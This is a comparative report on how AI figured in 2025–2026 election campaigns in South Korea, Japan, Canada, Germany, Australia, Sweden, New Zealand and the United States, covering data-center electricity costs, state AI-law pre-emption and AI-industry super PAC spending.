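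Ahn (2025), in *From AI to labor*, found that Lee Jae-myung's platform wanted the state to lead, while Kim's wanted backing from global technology companies. The candidates disagreed more sharply about electricity. Kim called nuclear power essential for AI and wanted to raise nuclear's share of the country's energy to 60%. Lee Jae-myung preferred renewables, though he stopped ruling out nuclear power as the vote approached.

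The promised sums far exceeded what the government was spending. Korea JoongAng Daily put the 2025 AI budget at 3.6 trillion won, after a supplementary bill had doubled it. Spread over a five-year presidency, 100 trillion won would come to 20 trillion a year, more than five times the 2025 budget. Experts told the newspaper that even half of the total would be hard to spend in one term without a realistic source of funds. An industry insider told The Asia Business Daily that the government was already struggling to obtain 18,000 GPUs.

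AI also came up in the first televised debate, on 18 May. According to *Lee Jae-myung, Lee Jun-seok clash over AI and economy*, by the journalist Lee Chung-jae, Lee Jun-seok said that giving everyone a service like ChatGPT would cost nearly 12 trillion won and asked how Lee Jae-myung would manage it. Lee Jae-myung called him too pessimistic. He wanted people to use AI as freely as they use calculators, and said public research money and private companies could jointly fund it. GDN Online's *Presidential candidates face off in South Korea* reports that he called the project "sovereign AI". The two candidates argued about the cost of an AI policy, whereas candidates in the American debates of 2024 never argued about AI policy in this way.

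South Korea's presidential election took place early because President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law in December 2024 and lost his office over it. Gallup Korea, which is separate from the American Gallup, interviewed 1,003 voters in the two days after the election. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Reasons for Voting for President Lee Jaemyung*, 27% of Lee's voters cited judgment on martial law, 17% his competence, 15% the economy and 9% his policies and pledges. AI was not among the reported answers. Some of those who named the economy may have had AI investment in mind, since Lee had presented it as the way to restore growth, but nothing in the survey suggests that AI decided many votes.

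Lee's program put democracy first. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI* (2025) reported that recovery from martial law was the first of the three visions in his campaign booklet, and that AI-led growth had replaced the basic-income-style promises of his previous campaign.

In office, Lee kept AI spending near the top of his agenda. His 2026 budget proposal included 10.1 trillion won for AI, which he described as more than triple the current year's amount. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026* (2025) shows that he was comparing it with the original 2025 budget, and puts the increase at about 79% over 2025 spending after mid-year additions. The government also planned a National Growth Fund of more than 100 trillion won over five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI, 35.3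 Trillion Won for R&D*. The total matches Lee's campaign promise, but the fund covers advanced strategic industries in general, not only AI.

Lee created a senior AI post in the presidential office, as he had promised. He also raised the science ministry to the level of a deputy prime minister, The Asia Business Daily reported, although Kim had promised this and Lee's booklet had left it out. In June 2026, alongside the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, he announced three industrial mega-projects worth 1,558 trillion won (Theresia, 2026). The projects cover semiconductors, AI data centers and "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines (Money Today, 2026). The sum is about 39 times the government's planned research budget for 2027, so companies would presumably have to pay for most of it.

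South Korea's National Assembly had already passed a general AI law in December 2024, which may be one reason the candidates argued so little about AI rules. The law, which took effect in January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very powerful systems.

### Team Mirai in Japan

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament that July. In the official election bulletin, Team Mirai promised economic growth through AI and self-driving vehicles, automated tax returns, online voting and full transparency about political money. It also printed a telephone number that voters could call to question an AI version of Anno.

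The party did much better in the lower house election of 8 February 2026. It won 11 of the 465 seats, after aiming for five, and received 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of the total, according to Asia Times (2026). An exit poll reported in Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026) found that 11.4% of voters without a party loyalty chose it. Andrew Yang, the closest American comparison, had won 2.8% in the New Hampshire primary, though Japan's proportional system is far more favorable to small parties.

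Those 3.97 million people were not necessarily voting on AI. Most other parties wanted to suspend or cut the consumption tax on food, while Team Mirai wanted to keep it. Analysts considered that a critical reason for its success, according to The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Anno told Jiji Press that his priority was lower social security premiums (*Team Mirai Prioritizes Lowering Social Security Premiums*, 2026). Exit polls found the party strongest among city dwellers in their forties and fifties, who pay those premiums, so the tax and welfare explanation fits well.

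AI was also marginal in the contest between the big parties. *Policy Debate by Party Leaders* (2026), a blog's account of the January debate at the Japan National Press Club, described a campaign about the consumption tax, the governing coalition and the number of foreigners in Japan. Jiji Press' *Security Policy Becomes Key Campaign Issue* (2026) identified defense as another issue. Voters ranked the economy and inflation first and social security next, according to CSIS's *Takaichi Dominates Japan's Lower House Election* (2026).

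Team Mirai's use of AI may have been as distinctive as its policy on AI. By March its chatbot had answered nearly 39,000 questions about its program and collected almost 6,200 suggestions. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) praised the party as a model for strengthening democracy with technology. The party was almost entirely hopeful about AI. Anno said that "Japanese people do not fear AI" and contrasted the West's Terminator with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of Japanese comics.

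The election's winner, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of the Liberal Democratic Party, also favored AI. Hogan Lovells' *Post Election Japan* (2026) described investment in AI, chips and cybersecurity as central to her government's economic strategy. In April her party published its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), a plan for an "AI-Driven Nation". It also proposed stronger oversight of AI, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). In the Cabinet Office's draft national AI plan, about three of the roughly 14 pages of measures deal with governance, and the rest with using AI, developing it and adapting society to it. Parliament passed Japan's AI law in May 2025, two months before the upper house election. The law promotes research and use, and contains no penalties for companies.

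### Canada and Germany

In Canada, an AI bill died because of the election. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament in January 2025, ending work on what would have been the country's first general AI law. Baker McKenzie's *An election is looming* (2025) noted that the next government would have to reintroduce the bill or write a new one.

In the campaign that followed, the parties' AI promises were mostly about money. The Liberals, under new leader Mark Carney, promised a 20% tax credit for AI projects at small and medium-sized companies that could show they were adding jobs, according to EY (2025). BetaKit's *Every platform promise #CDNtech cares about in the 2025 federal election* (2025), written for the technology industry, listed AI investment among the main issues, alongside taxes and dependence on the United States.

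For most other Canadians the issue was Donald Trump, who had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked of annexing it. GZERO Media's *Canada's political parties are united in offering plans to hit back* includes an interview with a lifelong member of the left-wing New Democratic Party who was voting for Carney because of Trump. The organizers of the two leaders' debates chose themes such as tariffs, the cost of living and public safety, but not AI.

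Carney won a minority government on 28 April 2025 and appointed Canada's first minister for AI two weeks later. The government funded computing power that Canada would control, but by the end of the year it had not reintroduced the AI bill.

Germany's conservatives also connected AI with national independence. In their program for the election of 23 February 2025, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party called "sovereign" AI and cloud services essential to rebuilding German industry. The passage appears in *Übersicht der Wahlprogramme zur Bundestagswahl 2025* (2024), a review of the party programs by Bitkom, the digital industry's association. The Wirtschaftsrat der CDU, a business group close to the Christian Democrats but formally separate from the party, demanded in its *Empfehlungen für die neue Bundesregierung* that Germany take a leading role in AI, and compared the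 country with the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and France.

Migration, security and the weak economy dominated the German campaign. The Christian Democrats won, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz set up a federal ministry for digital affairs. Germany is hard to rank by how much attention its campaign gave AI, because party programs show what the parties wanted but not how often their candidates talked about it.

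### A quiet campaign in Australia

Australia seemed a likely place for a campaign about AI risk. A 2023 Ipsos survey had found Australians more nervous about AI than any other nationality polled, according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*. The Labor government had proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and possible bans on systems dangerous to society, according to Information Age's *Labor vs Coalition tech policies to know this election* (2025). Labor was also working on a plan to develop Australia's AI industry.

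Yet hardly anyone campaigned on AI before the vote of 3 May 2025. In *The election campaign ignored AI. It's a dangerous blind spot*, Sinha wrote that he had heard no serious mention of it from the major parties or in the televised debates. His article is an opinion piece, and his claim that party platforms contained nothing on AI is hard to reconcile with Labor's proposed safeguards. But Brookes, a reporter covering the campaign, reached much the same conclusion in *The silence on tech policy is setting off alarm bells*. He found almost nothing about technology in a month of campaigning, despite an expected A$26 billion surge of investment in data centers and other AI infrastructure. The parties talked instead about the cost of living and Trump's trade policy, which AmCham Australia's *Australian Federal Election 2025* (2025) identified as the main influences on their platforms.

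Australians for AI Safety, an advocacy group, asked every party to support an AI Act and an AI safety institute that would test advanced systems. Three days before the election, it published a scorecard with its *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Greens got a "yes", while Labor and the conservative Coalition each got a question mark.

The group also cited a 2024 survey in which Australians named preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as their top priority for AI policy. The survey compared AI policies only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much Australians cared about AI relative to rent or health care.

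Labor won easily. In November 2025 it announced an AI safety institute, which it had not promised during the campaign. A week later it published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory safeguards it had proposed. Britain's Labour Party had also put off binding rules after winning in 2024, but Australian voters had heard so little about AI that Labor was hardly breaking a public promise.

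### Sweden and New Zealand in 2026

Before Sweden's general election of 13 September 2026, people on different sides of politics complained that the parties were neglecting technology. In March, the industry association TechSverige published an appeal titled *Make this fall's election a tech election* (2026). *Makten över framtiden* (Fjaestad and Vinge, 2026), a June report for a Social Democratic think tank, has a section titled "Why is there no AI politics?" and makes 11 proposals, including an active labor market policy and redistribution. The small Liberal party did have an AI policy, *AI och teknikutveckling*, which called for Sweden to become a leading AI country while protecting freedom, privacy and security.

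An employers' group and a labor-movement think tank are unlikely to have both complained that the subject was neglected if debate about it had been lively, although lobbyists and think tanks have an interest in making that complaint. Both made it before the last weeks of the campaign, so it does not cover that period.

Most Swedes in a 2025 survey by the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg had used a chatbot privately during the previous year, and nearly 10% did so daily (Weissenbilder, Wessman and Bergström, 2026, *AI blir vardag*). *Under ytan*, another Swedish survey report, found that many people were not convinced the benefits of AI would reach them or their children. It noted that the Swedish debate had long focused on innovation, efficiency and competitiveness.

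New Zealand is the clearest case of attention to AI growing between two elections. In 2023, Lensen complained in *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023) that there had been "barely a peep" from the parties, although an Ipsos survey had found 63% of New Zealanders nervous about AI. In early 2026 the discussion was still mostly about campaign ethics. The major parties agreed in 1News' *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026) that nobody should use AI to deceive voters.

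Parties were slow to release AI policies for New Zealand's election, scheduled for 7 November. The Greens called for a one-year halt to new data center permits. The following week, The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* reported that they were the only party to have released any AI policy for the election. The center-right government preferred light regulation. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon was urging business leaders to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and his finance minister hoped that AI would help make up for 8,700 public service job cuts.

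In September the opposition Labour Party published the fullest plan. It proposed an Office of AI to coordinate policy, an online safety regulator, a copyright framework, rules for data centers, and help for schools and small businesses (Mitchell, 2026, *Labour unveils AI plan with tougher rules in New Zealand*). Luxon's National Party had not replied to the questions on AI and other science policy that the Science Media Centre sent the parties for its *2026 Election Q&A*.

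### Promises by subject

The table groups the most prominent promises under four subjects. A dash means that no prominent promise on the subject appeared in coverage of the campaign, though a long manifesto may still contain one.

| Country | Investment and growth | Jobs | Children and online harm | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Funds of 100 trillion won; 50,000 GPUs; a free national chatbot | Training for 200,000 AI professionals | – | – |
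| Japan (Team Mirai) | AI, robotics and self-driving vehicles | Automation to relieve the labor shortage | – | – |
| Canada (Liberals) | 20% tax credit for AI projects | Credit only for companies adding jobs | – | – |
| Germany (Christian Democrats) | Sovereign AI and cloud services | – | – | – |
| Australia | A plan for AI capability (Labor) | – | – | A safety institute and an AI Act (Greens) |
| Sweden (Liberals) | Becoming a leading AI country | – | – | – |
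| New Zealand (Labour) | Help for small businesses that use AI | – | An online safety regulator | – |

Even the promises about jobs were mostly about supplying workers for AI or relieving a shortage of workers. Yang's question of what to do for people whose work disappears received much less attention. The Swedish think tank discussed it, but no party in the table made it a leading promise. New Zealand's parties gave more attention to copyright and data centers, which fit none of the four subjects, than to any kind of catastrophe.

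Catastrophic AI risk came up in only one of the seven campaigns, Australia's, where an advocacy group raised it and the Greens supported the group's demands. Even this case is marginal, because a safety institute and an AI Act could equally address fraud or discrimination. Labor's possible bans are weaker evidence, since they followed European rules that prohibit practices such as social scoring by governments, not powerful systems as such. No major party in the seven campaigns ran on catastrophic risk. The count excludes other countries that voted in 2025 and 2026, including Norway, the Netherlands and Hungary.

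### AI as an industrial race

South Korea's campaign suggests that politicians talk about AI when they can present it as a race between nations. Lee Jae-myung wanted his country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind only the United States and China. The race gave candidates a target and a reason to outbid each other. Because South Korea is home to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's largest makers of memory chips, a promise of investment could also mean jobs in places that voters knew. AI was discussed least in Australia's campaign, where the main proposal was a set of safeguards.

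The other countries fit the pattern less well. German conservatives used the language of industrial competition without making AI a leading issue, and the Swedish debate had focused on competitiveness for years when Fjaestad and Vinge asked where the AI politics was. In New Zealand, attention grew in 2026 mainly because parties out of power proposed restricting or regulating AI. Japan falls in between, since Team Mirai wanted to catch up with the leaders in AI but won votes largely on taxes and premiums.

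A race therefore seems to help politicians who already want to talk about AI, but it seems neither necessary nor enough to make AI a campaign issue. Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody has measured their campaigns on a single scale. Newspapers called AI central in South Korea's campaign and absent from Australia's, but counting minutes of debate or lines of speeches might show a smaller gap.

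### Comparing voters across countries

Worry about AI doesn't explain the pattern either. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, tied with Italians for the highest share, followed by Australians at 49%. South Koreans had the lowest share, 16%, although their candidates were talking about AI more than any others at the time. Low concern may even have made the subject attractive to politicians, who could promise a free chatbot without frightening many people.

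Americans are thus unusually worried about AI, but it is much harder to establish whether they also rank it unusually high among other issues. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked adults in 107 countries and areas to name their country's most pressing problem. In the median country, 23% gave an economic answer, 10% named work, 8% politics and government, and 7% safety and security. The economy was the most common answer in 71 of the 107. Gallup sorted the answers into 12 broad categories, and its summary gives no separate figure for AI, so fears of losing a job to AI may be counted under work.

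The two most comparable post-election surveys used different questions. Gallup Korea asked people why they had chosen a candidate, and AI was not among the reported answers. The American survey of November 2026 named data centers in its question, and over half of voters called them a major factor. Some of that gap surely reflects a real difference between the campaigns, since data centers had become a local grievance in the United States. But Korean voters might also have rated AI much higher if asked about it directly.

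## Data centers and state AI laws enter American campaigns, 2025 to mid-2026

AI became an issue in American campaigns in two ways. In several states, residents blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and candidates took up the complaint in the elections of November 2025. In Washington, Congress and then President Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI, and officeholders in both parties had to take sides. The complaint about electricity bills reached far more voters, but only the argument over state laws dealt with what AI systems might do, including catastrophic AI risk.

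### What data centers do to power bills

Data centers use about 4.5% of American electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects their share to reach between 9.5% and 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Many also serve video streaming and ordinary cloud storage, so AI does not account for all of their power use.

Complaints about data centers went beyond electricity. Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025) reports that a large complex can cover hundreds of acres and use millions of gallons of water. Fortune (2025) also cited tax breaks and the small number of local jobs. *New Polling on Virginians Views of Data Centers and Rising Energy Costs*, a survey by the environmental group CCAN Action Fund, tested several arguments for state action on data centers. Tax breaks for big corporations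 ranked highest, with 51% finding that argument extremely convincing, compared with 45% for electricity costs and 42% for water.

For most of the country, the evidence that data centers have raised bills is weak. *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) found that the average price rose 23% between 2019 and 2024, in line with inflation. Prices generally fell in real terms in the states where demand grew fastest. Much of a utility's spending goes on lines and equipment it has to maintain anyway, so a big new customer can reduce everyone else's share. Where prices did rise sharply, the main causes included aging equipment, storms, wildfires and state requirements for renewable energy. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, estimated that data centers slightly lowered average rates between 2015 and 2024, according to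 *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2026).

*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the review, which is a reason for caution, but the US Department of Energy funded Wiser and colleagues, whose results are consistent with the review's. Both teams warned that these findings might not hold in the future, because demand is now growing much faster than power plants and lines can be built.

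That has already happened in the region served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states, including New Jersey and Virginia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants offer to be available at times of peak demand in a future year. It buys enough capacity to cover the peak it forecasts plus a safety margin, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If PJM forecasts a lot of new data centers and few new plants can open in time, the price goes up for all capacity, including the capacity that serves households.

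PJM's capacity price rose from $29 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity for one day) to $270 for the year that began in June 2025. That month PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, raised its rates by 17% and blamed capacity prices, according to CBS News' *Skyrocketing electricity bills amp up race for New Jersey governor*.

Beer and colleagues attributed about half of that jump to growing demand, mostly from data centers. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found a larger effect, calculating that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of all capacity charges in four auctions up to mid-2026, as Utility Dive reported. The monitor compares each auction with a hypothetical one without data centers. Changes in PJM's own rules also pushed the price up, and the effects overlap, so they can't be added together. The 46% applies only to capacity charges, which are one part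 of the cost of electricity on customers' bills.

Most of this money pays for expected demand. Utility Dive reported that the monitor linked $6.5 billion of charges in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to data centers not yet built.

Electricity costs can be a good campaign issue even when the average burden is small. Americans spent slightly less than 1% of their income on home electricity in 2024, close to a record low, but Wiser and colleagues also cite a federal survey in which 34% of households had cut back on necessities to pay an energy bill.

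### The elections of November 2025

New Jersey and Virginia elected governors on 4 November 2025, and Georgia filled two seats on its Public Service Commission, which sets electricity rates. Democrats won all four contests after promising to hold down power bills. *How rising energy prices fueled Democratic victories* (Storrow, 2025) called the vote "the electricity election".

| Contest | Result | Data centers and bills at the time | Winner's message |
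|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia governor | Abigail Spanberger by 15.4 points | No sign of costs shifted to households so far; large increases forecast | Data centers should pay their "fair share" |
| New Jersey governor | Mikie Sherrill by about 14 points | A major cause of higher capacity prices | A state of emergency on energy costs and a freeze on rates |
| Georgia Public Service Commission | Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, nearly 63% each | Increases due mainly to gas prices and construction, including two nuclear reactors | Stop approving whatever the utility wants |

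The candidates who talked most about data centers were in Virginia, but data centers had done more to raise bills in another state. Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, and they use as much electricity as 60% of the state's households, according to Bisnow's *Data Centers' Role In Virginia Election Signals What's To Come*. But research for the state legislature had found no shift of costs to households, though it warned that bills could eventually rise by up to $40 a month. Virginia's utilities can also supply much of their own capacity, which partly shields customers from PJM's auctions.

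In her energy program, quoted by Tech Oversight (2025), Spanberger proposed that data centers pay their share of new power plants and transmission lines. Her Republican opponent, Winsome Earle-Sears, supported further growth and wanted to keep fossil-fuel plants open longer. Climate Power's *Spanberger Wins Gubernatorial Election After Holding Republicans Accountable for Soaring Energy Costs* counted six Spanberger ads that mentioned energy costs, with more than $2 million spent on them, and none from Earle-Sears. Climate Power is an advocacy group with an interest in the result. Bisnow, a property news service, reported that data centers came up in the candidates' only debate but doubted that they were the main issue statewide.

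Data centers mattered more in local races. John McAuliff, a Democrat who ran for the Virginia House of Delegates almost entirely on data centers and farmland, defeated the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, in a district that Republicans had held for decades. Heatmap's *This Virginia Election Was a Warning for Data Centers* also cites other advantages, such as a strong Democratic year, cuts to federal jobs in the area and a surname almost identical to a former governor's. VPAP's *Geary Higgins* reports that McAuliff won by 849 votes, 50.89% to 48.96%, and spent about two and a half times as much as Higgins. The margin was small enough that data centers or any of these other advantages could have decided the race.

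In nearby Prince William County, Ian Lovejoy, a Republican delegate who had tried to restrict where companies could build data centers, lost to a Democrat who wanted stricter scrutiny of them. Some other local races were also between two critics of data centers, so the issue gave voters little reason to prefer either candidate.

Georgia is outside PJM. Its main utility, Georgia Power, had raised bills six times in recent years, and a typical household was paying more than $175 a month, according to *Georgia Democrats win big over GOP incumbents* (Amy, 2025). That Associated Press report attributed the increases to natural gas and construction and didn't mention data centers, but the candidates did. Hubbard complained of "sweetheart deals" for technology companies, and Capitol Beat, a Georgia news service, credited the Democrats' victory to data centers combined with anger over rates.

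Republicans called the Georgia result a fluke because city elections had brought Atlanta Democrats to the polls. Turnout was only 30% of the previous year's. But Democrats also won Columbia County, an Augusta suburb that Trump had carried 62% to 37%, so Atlanta voters can't be the whole explanation. Days before Hubbard and Johnson took office, the old commission approved 10 gigawatts of new energy resources, 90% of it for expected data centers. Its staff had initially recommended firm approval of only about three gigawatts, according to NRDC's *Georgia Commission OKs Largest-Ever Energy Request Dominated by Speculated Data Centers*.

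### Whether voters were thinking about AI

Surveys suggest that voters in 2025 were concerned mainly with the cost of living, including energy, and only marginally with AI. The Associated Press polled over 17,000 voters in New York City and three states, including Virginia and New Jersey. In the preliminary results, about half of Virginia voters named the economy as their state's most important issue. In New Jersey, about a third named taxes and another third the economy, and roughly six in ten called utility bills a major problem. Neither AI nor data centers appeared in the published results.

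Upswing Research & Strategy's *NJ/VA Post-Election Survey* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It asked 600 voters each in New Jersey and Virginia to say in their own words what they had heard Sherrill or Spanberger say about energy. A quarter mentioned lower utility costs, but only 1% mentioned making data centers pay their fair share. Even in Virginia, where this was one of Spanberger's main themes, only 2% did.

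Opinion on data centers themselves was unsettled. Voters in the survey split 50–50 when asked to choose between a statement for building them in their state and one against. New Jersey voters favored building them by 52% to 47%, while Virginia voters were opposed by the same margin. The opposing statement was strongly worded, with references to billionaire executives and skyrocketing utility costs. When voters were asked for their general opinion of data centers, 35% were neutral and 6% had never heard of them.

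Upswing Research & Strategy's *Rising Utility and Energy Costs Offer an Opportunity for Democrats* (2025), a memo on the same survey, argued that voters had rewarded the two winners for focusing on energy. In New Jersey, utilities ranked second to groceries among the costs that worried people most. But when the survey asked whom voters trusted more on each of eight costs, the Democrats' 12-point lead on utilities was their smallest. It was also slightly smaller than their margins of victory, as one would expect if many people named the candidate they had already chosen.

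New Jersey voters disagreed about who was to blame for utility costs. In Emerson College Polling's *Jersey Voters Blame Governor, Utility Companies for Utility Costs*, 36% of Democrats blamed the utilities and 36% of Republicans blamed the Democratic governor, Phil Murphy. A researcher explained in Rutgers Center for Urban Policy Research's *Electricity prices surge to the forefront of NJ governor's race* that the state's governor can't do much about PJM's prices.

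Politicians and companies still treated the results as a warning about data centers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who was up for re-election in 2026, promised to make data centers pay more tax. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centers. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, and that PJM should buy the data centers' power in a separate auction.

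### The fight over pre-emption

By 2025, states had passed AI laws on very different subjects. Tennessee had protected musicians against imitations of their voices, Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring, and many states had restricted deepfakes. Congress had passed no general AI law. Technology companies complained that fifty sets of rules would slow them down, while critics of federal pre-emption replied that overriding state laws without replacing them would leave AI largely unregulated.

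On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority only if its provisions affected the federal budget. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the commerce committee, therefore rewrote the clause to deny certain broadband money to states that regulated AI. By then 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected to a ban on state AI regulation, and 17 Republican governors soon did too. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and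 artists, but dropped it about a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak. She then joined Democrats in proposing to remove the clause, and on 1 July the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

That count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the clause after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and so did other senators who had been willing to support it. The vote does show that few senators wanted to defend the ban on record once it was certain to lose.

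Trump kept trying to limit state AI laws. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In the autumn, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add pre-emption to the annual defense bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money under the order.

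Trump's order did not itself repeal any state law, since only a court or Congress can strike one down, though Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* describes it as limiting state regulation. The order also called for a draft federal law that would leave states free to legislate on child safety and most matters involving data centers. States could therefore have kept responding to complaints about power bills even if Trump had got everything he asked for.

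Two of the largest states, California and New York, meanwhile passed laws on catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed California's SB 1047 a year earlier, signed a milder law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In December, about a week after Trump's order, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

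### Divisions within each party

Republicans who supported pre-emption mostly saw AI as a race with China that the United States could lose under a patchwork of state laws. Their opponents in the party distrusted technology companies, defended the powers of the states, or both. Blackburn, who had defended Tennessee's AI law, began a campaign for governor of the state a month after the Senate vote. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that a president could not override state laws by executive order, and proposed state rules on both AI and data centers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri worried about electricity rates. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing, including for loss of human control.

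Virginia Republicans were split in the same way. Lovejoy had written a bill to regulate where data centers could go. The legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, vetoed it. It was the only one of 29 data center bills in 18 months that the legislature sent him.

Democrats were more united against pre-emption but disagreed about how strict to be. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had signed his state's AI law with reservations and favored a temporary federal ban on state AI laws. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national halt to data center construction. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania welcomed a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers while taking legal action against PJM over prices. His settlement capped PJM's auction price. The price in the latest auction was $325 per megawatt-day and would have been about $555 without the cap,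 according to Techstrong IT.

Candidates could infer little about their voters' views on AI from party affiliation. In a poll cited by GZERO Media, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither party seemed to have clear ownership of the issue, so a candidate could take either side without obviously leaving the party's mainstream.

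Super PACs backed by the AI industry opposed state-led regulation while rival groups supported stricter rules, which made it harder for candidates to avoid choosing a side. Colorado Politics' *AI is already reshaping US politics at every level* describes several candidates' positions. In January 2026 Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat seeking a House seat in Chicago, published an article praising AI as a potential life-saver for caregivers, a new subject for his largely working-class district. A month later Jace Yarbrough, a Republican candidate in Texas, wrote that America should "own the future of AI". On the other side, Jackson's rival Robert Peters had introduced bills in the Illinois senate to regulate the industry, and Alex Bores, running in Manhattan, had co-written the RAISE Act. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia made AI central to his re-election campaign.

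These candidates may not have been following their voters. An article on AI may well be written for donors, and Colorado Politics, despite its examples, judged that the details of technology regulation ranked lower as an election issue.

### What analysts expected of the midterms

A month before the 2025 elections, *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) predicted that the parties would move further apart on AI, mainly in how their campaigns used it, with one side using it far more than the other in 2026.

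After the elections, attention shifted to electricity bills. Bloomberg Government's *Election Shocks Underscore Power Bills as New Political Risk* (2025) said all signs suggested that electricity rates would be "pivotal" in the midterms. Axios' *Trump's focus on cultural issues amid high energy bills zaps Republicans* (2025) suggested that the president's economic record and attention to culture wars could hurt his party.

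Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media in early 2026 that AI would be "background music", adding to people's anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign. He expected the issue to reach voters through data centers, including their effect on electricity prices, and through protection for workers. GZERO Media wrote that Democrats could accuse Trump of handing the power grid and the job market to a few technology billionaires if prices and job losses grew, and that Republicans could take credit if the AI boom visibly strengthened the economy.

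By July, Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University had told Colorado Politics that this was "the first AI election from a substantive perspective".

Daponte-Smith's forecast would look right if most voters named the economy or another familiar subject as the top issue and candidates brought up AI mostly in connection with electricity bills and jobs. It would look wrong if many voters named AI itself, or if leading candidates in competitive races built their campaigns around it. Even if a high share of voters called data centers a major factor, that would not settle the question, because some of them would mean their electricity bills. Daponte-Smith also said it was worth watching whether a politician who emphasized AI could come to dominate either party, as Trump had done with trade.

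## Spending by AI-funded political groups in 2026

Two rival networks of super PACs, both with major donors from the AI industry, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future supported candidates who favored replacing state AI laws with light federal rules, while Public First supported candidates who favored stricter rules. Most of their advertisements in congressional races did not mention AI.

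### The two networks and their donors

The political group Leading the Future started in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of federal filings, lists donations of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million in total from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

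The main committee passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) explained.

On 31 August 2026 Build American AI announced a campaign to defend data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It told reporters it had $50 million in the bank, according to Sludge (2026). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group also launched Building the Future, a super PAC for state and federal candidates who share its views. Building the Future draws on the same core donors as the rest of the network and ran no advertisements until mid-October.

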